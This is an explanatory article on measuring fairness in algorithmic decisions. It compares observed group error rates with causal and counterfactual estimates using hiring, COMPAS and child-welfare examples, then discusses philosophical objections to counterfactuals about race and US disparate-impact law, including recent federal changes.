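Without group membership, the model satisfies equalized odds but misstates people's risk. Among people it scores at 50%, the actual risk is 70% in one group and 21% in the other. Adding group membership corrects the scores and improves accuracy for both groups, but it creates a 38-point gap in true positive rate. An auditor who looked only at that gap would prefer the less accurate model. The auditor might still object that, at a cut-off of 0.5, the more accurate model misses more than half of the cases in one group. That cut-off makes sense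 only if a missed case is exactly as bad as a false alarm, so a hospital that considers missed cases worse should lower it.

### Comparing people with similar scores

An evaluator who knows how the groups differ can check whether that difference explains a gap. Pfohl and colleagues do this by reweighting the whole population so that it resembles one group in V, which can be the features, the outcome or the score. To make the population resemble the Green group, the evaluator gives each person with V = v the weight P(A = Green | V = v), then subtracts the model's performance in this weighted population from its actual performance for Green people. A difference of zero suggests that V explains why the model performs differently for Green people than for everyone else.

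For the second job, let V be the score. Applicants who score 0.2 get a weight of one half, because half of them are Green. Those who score 0.6 get a weight of 1, and those who score 0.9 get a weight of 0. The true positive rate in the weighted population is 75%, the same as for Green applicants, so the difference is zero.

Suppose the software underestimates some Green applicants, and 40% of those who score 0.2 are qualified. Green's true positive rate falls to 300 / 500, or 60%. The weighted population contains the equivalent of 250 Blue and 250 Green applicants with a score of 0.2. Of these, 50 Blue and 100 Green applicants are qualified, so the weighted population's true positive rate is 300 / 450, or 67%. The difference of −7 points reveals a problem that the distribution of scores does not explain. The comparison does not test scores of 0.6, because only Green applicants have them.

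In simulations with 70,000 people per setting, the method generally behaved as the theory predicts. Pfohl and colleagues also applied it to two prediction tasks using Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. The first was to predict whether each of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The second was to predict whether each of about 730,000 people with low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

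In predicting income, recorded features such as education, occupation and hours worked explained much of the difference in model performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity helped only a little. In predicting insurance coverage, the recorded features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded characteristics therefore seem to differ in insurance coverage by race or ethnicity, a difference that a model without that information would miss. Because the true causal graph for these data is unknown, the results show which explanations fit the data but do not establish why the groups differ.

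A bad model can pass the weighted test. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership, even one that guesses at random, will show no difference once the evaluator controls for its features. The test should therefore accompany ordinary accuracy checks in each group. *Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing weighting with matching, which pairs similar people from different groups and leaves out anyone without a close match. This avoids comparing dissimilar people, but the result covers only those who have a counterpart.

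### Records that leave people out

Often the evaluator's data don't represent everyone the model will judge, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it turned away would have, and no one can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an evaluator can still measure demographic parity. For other metrics, the evaluator must either use only data on the people accepted or predict the missing outcomes.

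Pfohl and colleagues analysed when a model that fits the selected records remains calibrated for the whole population. The best predictor that uses both a person's features and group remains calibrated if selection depends only on those features or group, but not if it depends on the outcome.

Their simulations illustrate the difference. In one, 80% of people with the positive outcome and 40% of those without it enter the data, whatever their group. People with a true chance of 50% then appear to have a chance of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, so the scores are equally inflated in both groups. In another simulation, 80% of people without the outcome enter the data in both groups, but only 50% of those with it do in one group and 25% in the other. A true chance of 50% then looks like 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that uses group membership could reproduce these figures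 and appear perfectly calibrated for both groups in the selected data, while underestimating everyone's chance, and the second group's much more. An evaluator could not detect this from the selected records alone, and so needs to know how people entered the data.

### Outcomes that the decision changed

Complete records can also mislead if past decisions changed the outcomes. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which pupils will fail an exam, so that teachers can offer them tutoring. Everyone who receives tutoring passes, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice.

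Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and the model flags exactly those pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys receive tutoring and pass. The records then show that 80 boys passed and that the model had flagged 20 of them, a false positive rate of 25%. The rate for girls is zero, because the model flagged none of the 60 who passed. The model appears biased against boys, but it was right about who would fail without tutoring, and its 20 apparent errors are the boys whom tutoring helped.

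The remedy is again to measure errors against Y⁰, the outcome without an intervention. For the tutoring model, both counterfactual false positive rates are zero. Coston and colleagues think that changing the protected attribute instead could do harm here. If a girl is likely to fail because earlier teachers neglected her, predicting her outcome as if she had always been a boy may deny her the tutoring she needs.

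Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who did receive the intervention, so an evaluator needs three assumptions to estimate these error rates:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision actually made, and a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.
- **Exchangeability.** The records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without an intervention.
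- **Positivity.** Everyone had some chance of not receiving the intervention.

The evaluator then builds two models. One estimates ŝ₀(X), the chance of a bad outcome without an intervention for someone with features X. The other estimates π̂(X), the chance that such a person would have received the intervention. With T = 1 for people who received it and T = 0 for the rest, each person gets the value

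v = ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π̂(X))] · (Y − ŝ₀(X)).

For people who received the intervention, v is the first model's estimate. For the others, the formula corrects the estimate by its actual error, and the correction is larger for people who were likely to receive the intervention. If someone had a 75% chance of the intervention but did not get it, the error is multiplied by four, because this person represents themselves and three similar people who did get it. The estimated true positive rate is the sum of v over everyone the model flagged, divided by the sum of v over everyone. Statisticians call these estimates doubly robust because they approach the true value as the sample grows if either model is correct.

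Coston and colleagues tested the effect of making a model "fair" according to recorded outcomes. They simulated 100,000 people in two equal groups with the same risk. Without treatment, 40% of people would have a bad outcome. Treatment cut each person's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The researchers then adjusted an accurate risk score with a standard method for equalising error rates. Because the model produces scores, the false negative rate in the table is the average of 1 minus the score among people with a bad outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among the rest.

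| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| **Before adjustment** | | |
| False negative rate, recorded outcomes | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| False negative rate, without treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate, recorded outcomes | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| False positive rate, without treatment | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **After adjustment** | | |
| False negative rate, recorded outcomes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
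| False negative rate, without treatment | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate, recorded outcomes | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate, without treatment | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The original score was equally good at identifying who needed treatment in both groups. The adjustment removed a 2-point gap in the recorded false negative rate and created a 6-point gap in the counterfactual one. It also made the score worse at identifying people in need in both groups, especially in the group that had already received less treatment. Coston and colleagues prove that equalising the recorded rates also equalises the counterfactual rates only under a restrictive balance condition. That condition seems unlikely to hold if, for instance, people with the same risk had different chances of treatment depending on their group.

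A similar problem appeared in data from more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model that estimated the risk if a case were not investigated appeared poorly calibrated by race when compared with recorded outcomes. This happened because cases involving black families were more likely to be investigated, which reduced the chance of another report. The model was well calibrated for both black and white families when evaluated with doubly robust estimates.

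No one can check those estimates against the true Y⁰, so the researchers looked at later decisions by social workers. If the agency investigated the half of calls that this model scored highest, those calls would include 73% of the cases in which the agency later placed a child outside the home. With a model trained on recorded outcomes, they would include just over half. This supports the estimates as long as social workers are good judges of risk.

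Exchangeability is the weakest assumption, because no data can confirm that the records include every relevant influence. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients whose chance to recover depends on whether doctors continue treatment. Doctors may base that decision on unrecorded bedside observations and on the same prognosis that the model is supposed to provide. The paper therefore uses standard metrics only for cases where the outcome is certain. For the rest, instead of assuming exchangeability, it uses experts' judgments of what would have happened, though these can be wrong.

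Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) evaluated a COVID-19 model that helped an American health system decide which patients to transfer to specialised hospitals. It estimated the model's error rates in predicting outcomes without a transfer, for 3,519 patients in six groups defined by age and race. Most of the disparity was between older and younger patients. But outcomes without a transfer are observed only for patients who weren't transferred, and too few of them were younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for that group's false negative rate.

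### How far small data errors can move a metric

When an evaluator suspects a problem with the data but can't correct it, one option is to calculate how bad it would have to be to change the conclusion. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, provide a general method for this, known as causal sensitivity analysis. It needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, and it covers three kinds of bias:

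- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome is a stand-in for the one that matters, such as a performance review for the quality of someone's work. The evaluator sets a limit on how often the two differ.
- **Selection.** Some of the relevant population is missing. The limit is the share of people missing.
- **Other policies of the organisation.** A bank that charges one group higher interest makes its members less likely to repay. The limit is the average effect of the policy on the outcome.

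The evaluator draws a causal graph for the suspected bias and chooses a limit. A computer then searches for the smallest and largest values the metric can take across all causal models that fit the graph, the limit and the data.

Model 1 shows how wide such a range can be. Its recorded gap in true positive rate is 20 points, but suppose the company could have misjudged whether up to 5% of the 2,000 applicants, or 100 people, were qualified. If 100 of the rejected Green applicants recorded as qualified were really unqualified, Green's true positive rate would be 240 / 300, or 80%, and the gap would disappear. If this were true instead of 100 rejected Blue applicants recorded as qualified, Blue's rate would be 100%, and the gap would double to 40 points. Neither error would change the 20-point gap in selection rate. Applicants missing from the records could change it, but if 5% were missing,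 the true gap would still be between 13 and 25 points.

Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult census data, then allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. Under those assumptions, the gap in error rates could be as large as the metric allows. This worst case assumes that the errors fall where they change the result most, and random errors would have much less effect. But errors in real data are often far from random. The researchers also reviewed the field's common benchmark datasets and found proxy labels in 69%, selection bias in 85% and the effects of other policies in 85%, with at least one of these problems in every dataset.

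They then trained several types of model on 14 datasets to satisfy different criteria and compared how far each metric could move. Demographic parity was the most robust. Gaps in false positive or false negative rates could move further, and equalized odds further still, because they measured it as the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity, which compares outcomes among people with the same decision, was the most fragile overall, although the ranking varied between datasets. Demographic parity is robust because it ignores the outcome, so evaluators can't use it to check whether qualified people in both groups get the same chance.

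Knowing how the errors arise can narrow the range considerably. In the COMPAS data, the recorded outcome misses reoffenders whom the police never caught. If every recorded reoffence is genuine and, within each group, a reoffender's chance of being caught is unrelated to the model's prediction, then the recorded false negative rate is correct no matter how many offences go unrecorded. This is because the model's predictions for the reoffenders who were caught are representative of its predictions for all reoffenders in that group. The recorded false positive rate can still be wrong, because some of the people it counts as wrongly flagged did reoffend. These conclusions depend on the assumption about who gets caught, and Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to calculate the range with as few assumptions as possible first, to see which ones the result depends on.

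## How far can a counterfactual estimate be trusted?

Bad records can distort a counterfactual estimate, just as they can distort an error rate. The estimate also depends on a causal graph, which may be wrong, and even with the right graph, many different answers may fit the data. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that it even makes sense to ask what would have happened to a Green applicant "if she had been Blue".

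### One dataset, three graphs

Half of Model 1's 20-point selection gap was direct and half came through the certificate, assuming that group membership affects who holds it. Suppose instead that group membership and the certificate are associated only because both depend on the region where a person's family settled. The certificate is then a confounder, and the 10 points it contributes are spurious.

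The direct effect also disappears in a third possible graph, where the software never uses the applicant's group but does use work experience, which the company left out of its analysis.

| | Blue applicants with experience | Green applicants with experience | Selection rate with experience | Selection rate without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 75% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| No certificate | 50% | 25% | 40% | 0% |

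These figures reproduce Model 1's selection rates exactly. Among Blue certificate holders, for example, the software selects 75% × 80% + 25% × 40% = 70%. If group membership affects both experience and the certificate, the whole gap is indirect.

| Graph | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects the certificate | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Group and certificate share a cause | −10 | 0 | −10 |
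| Group affects the certificate and experience, and the software ignores group | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The company's records are the same in every row, but the remedy depends on which graph is correct. Under the first graph, if the software stopped using group, the company would be left with Model 3, which still disadvantages Green applicants through the certificate. Under the second, the same change would make the software counterfactually fair. Under the third, it would have no effect, because the software already doesn't use group.

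Recording experience would reveal the third case, but the company cannot distinguish the first two using its table alone. It would need outside evidence, such as whether schools in Green neighbourhoods offer the course. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that researchers who disagree about a result can redraw a mediator as a confounder, and that such choices rest on moral views as well as facts. The problem is worse for methods that permit some paths and forbid others, because they assume that the analyst knows the graph, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes.

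A paired test avoids part of the problem because it doesn't need a causal graph. If the company can run the software twice on each file, changing only the recorded group, it will find an average difference of 10 points in the first two cases and none in the third. The test can't show whether the certificate is a mediator or a confounder, because the certificate is the same in both runs.

### What no amount of data can settle

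Now suppose the company knows that the first graph is right and that no unrecorded factor affects both the certificate and selection. It also knows that 60% of Blue applicants hold the certificate and that 40% of all Blue applicants would have held it had they been Green. It still doesn't know which applicants make up that 40%. It could be that a third of the Blue certificate holders would have gone without it and nobody would have gained it, or that every holder would have gone without it and every other Blue applicant would have had it.

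*Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) explains that averages are easier to estimate than individual effects because an analyst can compare similar people in different groups but can't observe the same person in both. For the same reason, the correlation in Silva's test-score example is unknown.

The company can still calculate the range of answers that fit what it knows, an approach statisticians call partial identification. For example, a Blue certificate holder has a 70% chance of selection. If she had been Green, her chance of holding the certificate would have been between 0 and two-thirds. Model 1 selects 60% of Green applicants with the certificate and 10% of those without it, so her chance of selection would have been between 10% and 43%.

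| Blue applicant | Actual chance of selection | Chance had she been Green |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 70% | 10% to 43% |
| Without the certificate | 20% | 10% to 60% |

The first range is wide, but it still shows that Model 1 is not counterfactually fair to Blue certificate holders, who would have done worse as Green applicants. Blue applicants without the certificate might have done better or worse. If we also assume that being Green never helps anyone get the certificate, the first range narrows to 43% and the second to 10%. The company would have to defend that assumption with something other than its hiring records.

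*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, applies this idea when the analyst doesn't know the graph either. The method has four steps:

1. **Find candidate graphs.** An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference tests which variables are statistically independent and identifies the graphs that could have produced the pattern, including graphs with hidden common causes. The analyst then discards those that contradict background knowledge, such as a graph in which a criminal record influences a defendant's race.
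2. **Divide people into hidden types.** A type determines what a person's record and score would be under each value of the attribute. If hidden causes connect four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 types per hidden cause are enough to reproduce both the data and the effect of interest. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that the relationships are linear.
3. **Sample models that fit.** A computer starts from a random guess, assigns each person a type consistent with their record, re-estimates how common each type is, and repeats. Each round produces a complete causal model and therefore one value for the effect. For COMPAS, the researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000.
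4. **Report an interval.** The method pools the values from all the candidate graphs, sorts them, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

In a simulation with 50,000 people, the researchers knew the true effects, and their intervals contained all of them. They then applied the method to the COMPAS data and asked what affects the chance of a risk score above 5 out of 10. The table gives their 95% intervals in percentage points. The table reverses the paper's sign for the direct effect so that the three effects add up to the gap.

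| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants against others | 25.4 | 0 (set by the graph) | 0 (set by the graph) | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 against under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men against women | 6.3 | 0 (set by the graph) | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

Three intervals exclude zero: those for the spurious effect of race and for the direct and indirect effects of age. The result for race is less informative than it looks, because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score, so the spurious effect is the observed gap with a margin for sampling error. Under the same graph, COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair by race, however large the gap is. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect may still be unfair, because software could infer something like a defendant's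 postcode and use it against African-American defendants.

Plečko and Bareinboim, by contrast, found both direct and indirect effects of race on Northpointe's predictions in records from the same county. The two studies group defendants differently, but they disagree mainly because one graph has arrows from race that the other leaves out. The intervals don't reflect uncertainty about which arrows belong in the graph, because Rho and colleagues ended up with only one graph for each attribute.

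The direction of the age effect is also unsettled. Elsewhere, the paper puts the direct effect of being over 30 at between −23.5 and 0.1 points, and the same effect averaged over all defendants at between −0.4 and 9.8. These ranges apparently describe different sets of defendants, but a reader who saw only one could get the sign wrong.

For sex, every interval in the table includes zero, but the paper finds effects in smaller groups. Among women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, the chance of a high score would have been 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points higher had they been men. Among women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have been 2.0 to 40.8 points lower.

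A larger sample would narrow these intervals only partly, because it reduces sampling error but cannot show what the same person's score would have been in another group. When models fit the data equally well, the weight each gets depends on the assumptions made before sampling. A cautious analyst can report the lowest and highest sampled values instead of the middle 95%.

Paired tests of software largely escape this difficulty. An evaluator can give software both versions of a file and compare the outputs, allowing for random variation if the software is a language model. An employer who has seen one version of an application can't judge the other as if seeing it for the first time. Estimates of decision counterfactuals, such as Coston and colleagues' error rates, lie in between. They need each person's outcome under only one decision, so the data can determine them if exchangeability and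 the other assumptions hold.

### Can anyone switch race or sex?

In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and goes about New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) agrees that the sketch portrays discrimination but denies that such an experiment isolates the effect of race.

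To isolate an effect, a researcher must change one thing about a person and leave the rest alone. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race can't be changed on its own like this. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics accept, skin colour matters in America because slavery, segregation and other practices attached a social meaning to it. Those practices also shaped where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their qualifications. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay while holding history, institutions and language constant.

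If a researcher managed to remove all of this, only a physical feature would remain, and disliking that feature would be like disliking freckles. The dislike might be irrational or mean, but society would have no special reason to pass laws against it. On this argument, an experiment that completely isolated race would remove the reason for studying race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal graphs. In the Berkeley example, write S for sex, D for the choice of department and A for admission. The graph corresponds to two equations:

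D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect, the analyst changes S in the second equation and leaves D as it was. This assumes modularity, which means that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, rather than a separate effect of it. If women applied to mathematics departments as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, and an admissions committee might respond to it differently. They compare this to measuring the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass, which are what Catholicism consists of rather than results of it.

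This objection is most damaging to the division into direct and indirect effects, but it also applies to methods that count only certain indirect paths as unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that these methods still start by switching race between white and black at the top of a diagram.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would let an analyst change one person's race in a counterfactual. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, an analyst can't reset it in one person. The remaining option is a biological theory, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also think counterfactual questions about race are too vague to have one answer. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. To judge whether it would have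 lent to her had she not been Latina, we have to decide which imagined Nora is most similar to the real one, and people with different views of society will choose differently.

None of this affects decision counterfactuals, because a company can hire or reject the same applicant without changing who she is.

### Testing a signal

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the employer, rather than the applicant, as the subject of the experiment. The researcher can then change the race that the employer perceives. Everything that happened to the applicant before that stays fixed, which gives the experiment a clear starting point. Political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow prefer to speak of a signal of race, because a researcher controls the name on the page but not what the reader perceives.

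Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't share a single perception of race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an applicant's race also affects how employers read the rest of the file. If two résumés from a city with segregated schools list a high school diploma without naming the school, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse, and so value the diplomas differently. Naming the same mostly white school on both résumés may also suggest something different about the Black applicant than about the white one.

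Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, show how the choice of controls depends on what perceiving race involves. If a prosecutor's perception of a defendant as Black includes the perception that the defendant is probably poor, then a researcher who compares only defendants of equal wealth removes part of the effect of perceiving race. That comparison might still be the right way to measure discrimination, but only if prosecutors may fairly take wealth into account, which is a moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about race and fair treatment, but they don't say that such tests are impossible.

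These objections don't undermine the basic finding of a paired test in a software audit. If a Green name lowers the score of an otherwise identical file, the software responded to the name, whatever race is. The test doesn't settle whether to call this the effect of race or whether it is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with matched applicants can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with matching credentials deserve the same treatment.

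### Stating exactly what changes

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think the reply about perception concedes too much. They argue that race itself can be a cause if we describe the situation at two levels. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, but redness can still be a cause.

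In the same way, a person's race is a high-level description of many detailed facts. The researcher specifies an alignment, a rule for which combinations of those facts count as which race. Changing someone's race in the model means changing the facts that make it up. The model therefore doesn't require race to vary independently of those facts, which constructivists are right to say is impossible.

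The high-level description is valid only if it is causally consistent. Every detailed change that the alignment counts as a move from Blue to Green must have the same effect on the outcome, or nearly the same effect in a looser version of the test. Suppose a Green name lowers an applicant's chance of selection by 2 points and a Green dialect lowers it by 15. If either one counts as a change of group, "the effect of being Green" has no single value, and the auditor should report the two effects separately. Hofmann and colleagues found this kind of difference between naming a group and writing in its dialect.

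This reply makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to decide which facts belong in the alignment. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral. A test that holds the certificate fixed is incomplete if the certificate counts as part of being Green, but may be right if it doesn't.

### Treating the estimate as conditional

A third reply makes a weaker claim. Silva quotes the original paper on counterfactual fairness, which advises researchers to treat the untestable parts of a causal model as provisional conjectures. An estimate then means that, if the model is right, the decision would have changed. Anyone who disagrees can point to the arrow or equation they reject and recalculate the estimate without it.

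Silva rejects the claim that race cannot be a cause, because some aspects of race could have effects even if no single intervention obviously controls all of them. This is a good answer to anyone who would abandon causal questions about race altogether. It is less effective against Kasirzadeh and Smart, because an estimate conditional on a model still needs a clear account of what the model changes. "If she had been Blue" could mean changing her name, her school, her parents or the whole history of her town.

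Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that developers answer several questions before using such an estimate. What definition of race does the model use, and whom did the developers consult about it? What stays fixed in the imagined case, and why? What does turning race into a variable leave out? Would the result change if the counterfactual were evaluated differently?

In the hiring example, the answers might lead the company to ask how many more Green applicants the software would select if the schools in their neighbourhoods offered the certificate course. This narrower question leaves out much of what it means to be Green, so answering it can't establish that the software is counterfactually fair in Kusner's sense. But it doesn't require anyone to imagine the same person with a different race, and the company could compare its estimate with what happens when a school starts offering the course.

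## Why report both, and in what form?

Bad records can distort group rates, and a counterfactual estimate can change with the causal graph. The case for reporting the two together anyway rests on four premises:

1. Observed rates show how large a disparity is and who bears it, with few causal assumptions.
2. Counterfactual estimates help to show where a disparity comes from, but most of them need causal assumptions that the records can't confirm.
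3. In general, nobody can calculate one from the other.
4. The people who act on an evaluation need to know both the size of a disparity and its source.

The hiring example supports the third premise. Model 2 selects the same share of both groups even though being Green raises an applicant's chance of selection. Model 3 passes every paired test but still has a 10-point gap between the groups.

The fourth premise holds only for some readers. A regulator deciding which of 500 employers to investigate can start with selection rates alone. A rejected applicant who suspects her name was the reason mainly needs a paired test. But a company deciding what to change needs both. It can't tell what to fix from a 20-point gap alone, and if it finds a direct effect, it still can't tell how much of the gap would remain after removing that effect. Pfohl and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to add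 explicit causal assumptions when they compare a model's performance across groups.

### Three objections

A company that calculates ten measures can publish the two that look best. Each side in the COMPAS dispute relied on the rate that suited it. Causal estimates add more choices, because an employer and its accuser could each pick the causal graph that favours them. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* shows how the choice of graph can change the explanation for the gender gap in the Adult census data. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, most of the gap was a direct effect. With two confounders (household relationship and native country) and two mediators (working hours and occupation), 97% of the gap was spurious, and the paper found "no substantial discrimination".

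A company can guard against this problem by choosing the measures and the graph before seeing any results, leaving a dated copy with someone outside the company, and publishing the graph and the results for every chosen measure. Reporting less would not solve the problem, since a company that publishes one number has been as selective as it can be. The graph may still be slanted, but readers can at least challenge it. In the second Adult analysis, for instance, they could object that the relationship variable is a poor confounder, because whether someone is a husband or a wife depends on their sex.

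Causal estimates can also look more exact than they are. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon, concludes that a model trained on the Adult data must eliminate "at least" 16.5 points of its gender gap, the part due to a direct effect. The paper gives no margin of error, and the estimate would be different under another causal graph.

This is a good reason to report ranges and to say which uncertainties they leave out. Observed rates should have ranges too, because errors in a small share of the company's records could erase or double Model 1's gap in true positive rate. When the range for a causal effect includes both zero and the whole gap, the evaluator should write that the data are not enough to answer the question, as Bhadane and colleagues did for Berkeley.

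The remaining objection is the effort required. Group rates take little work to calculate for anyone who has the records. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course notes, calculates them for 5,278 COMPAS defendants in a few lines of code. For a small employer, the harder problem is having too few applicants to estimate the gap precisely. Suppose a firm selects 20 of 40 Blue applicants and 12 of 40 Green ones. The rates are 50% and 30%, as in Model 1, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 41 points against Green applicants to 1 point in their favour.

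A paired test is more useful here. The firm can run its software twice on each of the 80 files and see which decisions change, without a statistician or a causal graph. The vendor could also run the test once and share the result with all its customers, but each would still need its own selection rates. If a full causal analysis is beyond a small firm, it can draw the causal graph it believes is right, leave the effects blank and say why.

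### How the two measures relate to discrimination law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts often interpret "because of" to mean that the decision would have been different if the person's group had been different (the but-for test). This test is central to disparate treatment claims, although since 1991 a plaintiff can also succeed by showing that group was one of several motives.

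A paired test comes closest to answering the but-for question. If Model 1 rejects a Green applicant but selects the same file when the group is changed to "Blue", group changed the decision. But disparate treatment is intentional, so a court would still have to decide whether the company intended what its software did.

Disparate impact starts from observed rates. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Government lawyers set out the procedure in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact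 Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused an alternative practice with less impact.

For the first step, employers and agencies often use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule treats a selection process as suspect if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. It is a looser version of demographic parity. Model 1 fails because its lower selection rate, 30%, is 60% of its higher rate, 50%. Model 3 just passes because its rates are 40% and 50%, a ratio of exactly 80%.

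Because the rule uses a ratio, it can pass a large gap in selection rates and flag a small one. Selecting 90% of one group and 72% of another passes, with a gap of 18 percentage points, while selecting 10% and 7% fails, with a gap of 3.

Even the first step requires more than a gap in rates. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon cannery's unskilled workers were mostly non-white and its other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The court wants to know how the groups' rates would change without the practice, which is a different causal question from Kusner's. In Model 3, the gap would close if the software gave the certificate no weight.

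The second step is to decide which pathways are acceptable. If people need the certificate to do the job, the employer can defend the 10 points that come through it. If they don't, the certificate is like the diploma in *Griggs*. The direct effect is different, because Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. In Plečko and Bareinboim's terms, the law can accept a mediator as legitimate but not a deliberate direct path from group to decision.

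An employer who knows only the rates can also break the law by acting on them. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Evidence about where the gap came from and whether the exam suited the job would have mattered more than the size of the gap.

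### Disparate impact after Executive Order 14281

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end federal enforcement of disparate-impact liability. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to take all "appropriate action" to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits.

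Other federal agencies have followed. The Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

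The most detailed attack on the doctrine is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so liability for effects alone pushes employers towards racial quotas. To avoid a conflict with the Constitution, the Office of Legal Counsel would find disparate impact only where the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It proposes three changes:

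- Employers would need only a rational business reason for a practice. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and offer facts to support this from the start of the case.
- Plaintiffs would also have to identify an alternative that works just as well and costs no more.

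On this reading, Model 3 would probably be safe, because a professional certificate resembles the requirements the opinion presumes to be job-related. The direct effect in Model 1 would still be a problem. The opinion also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so an observed disparity would remain relevant.

Former EEOC and Labor Department leaders have disputed the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two theories as compatible and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related. This objection has support in the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness.

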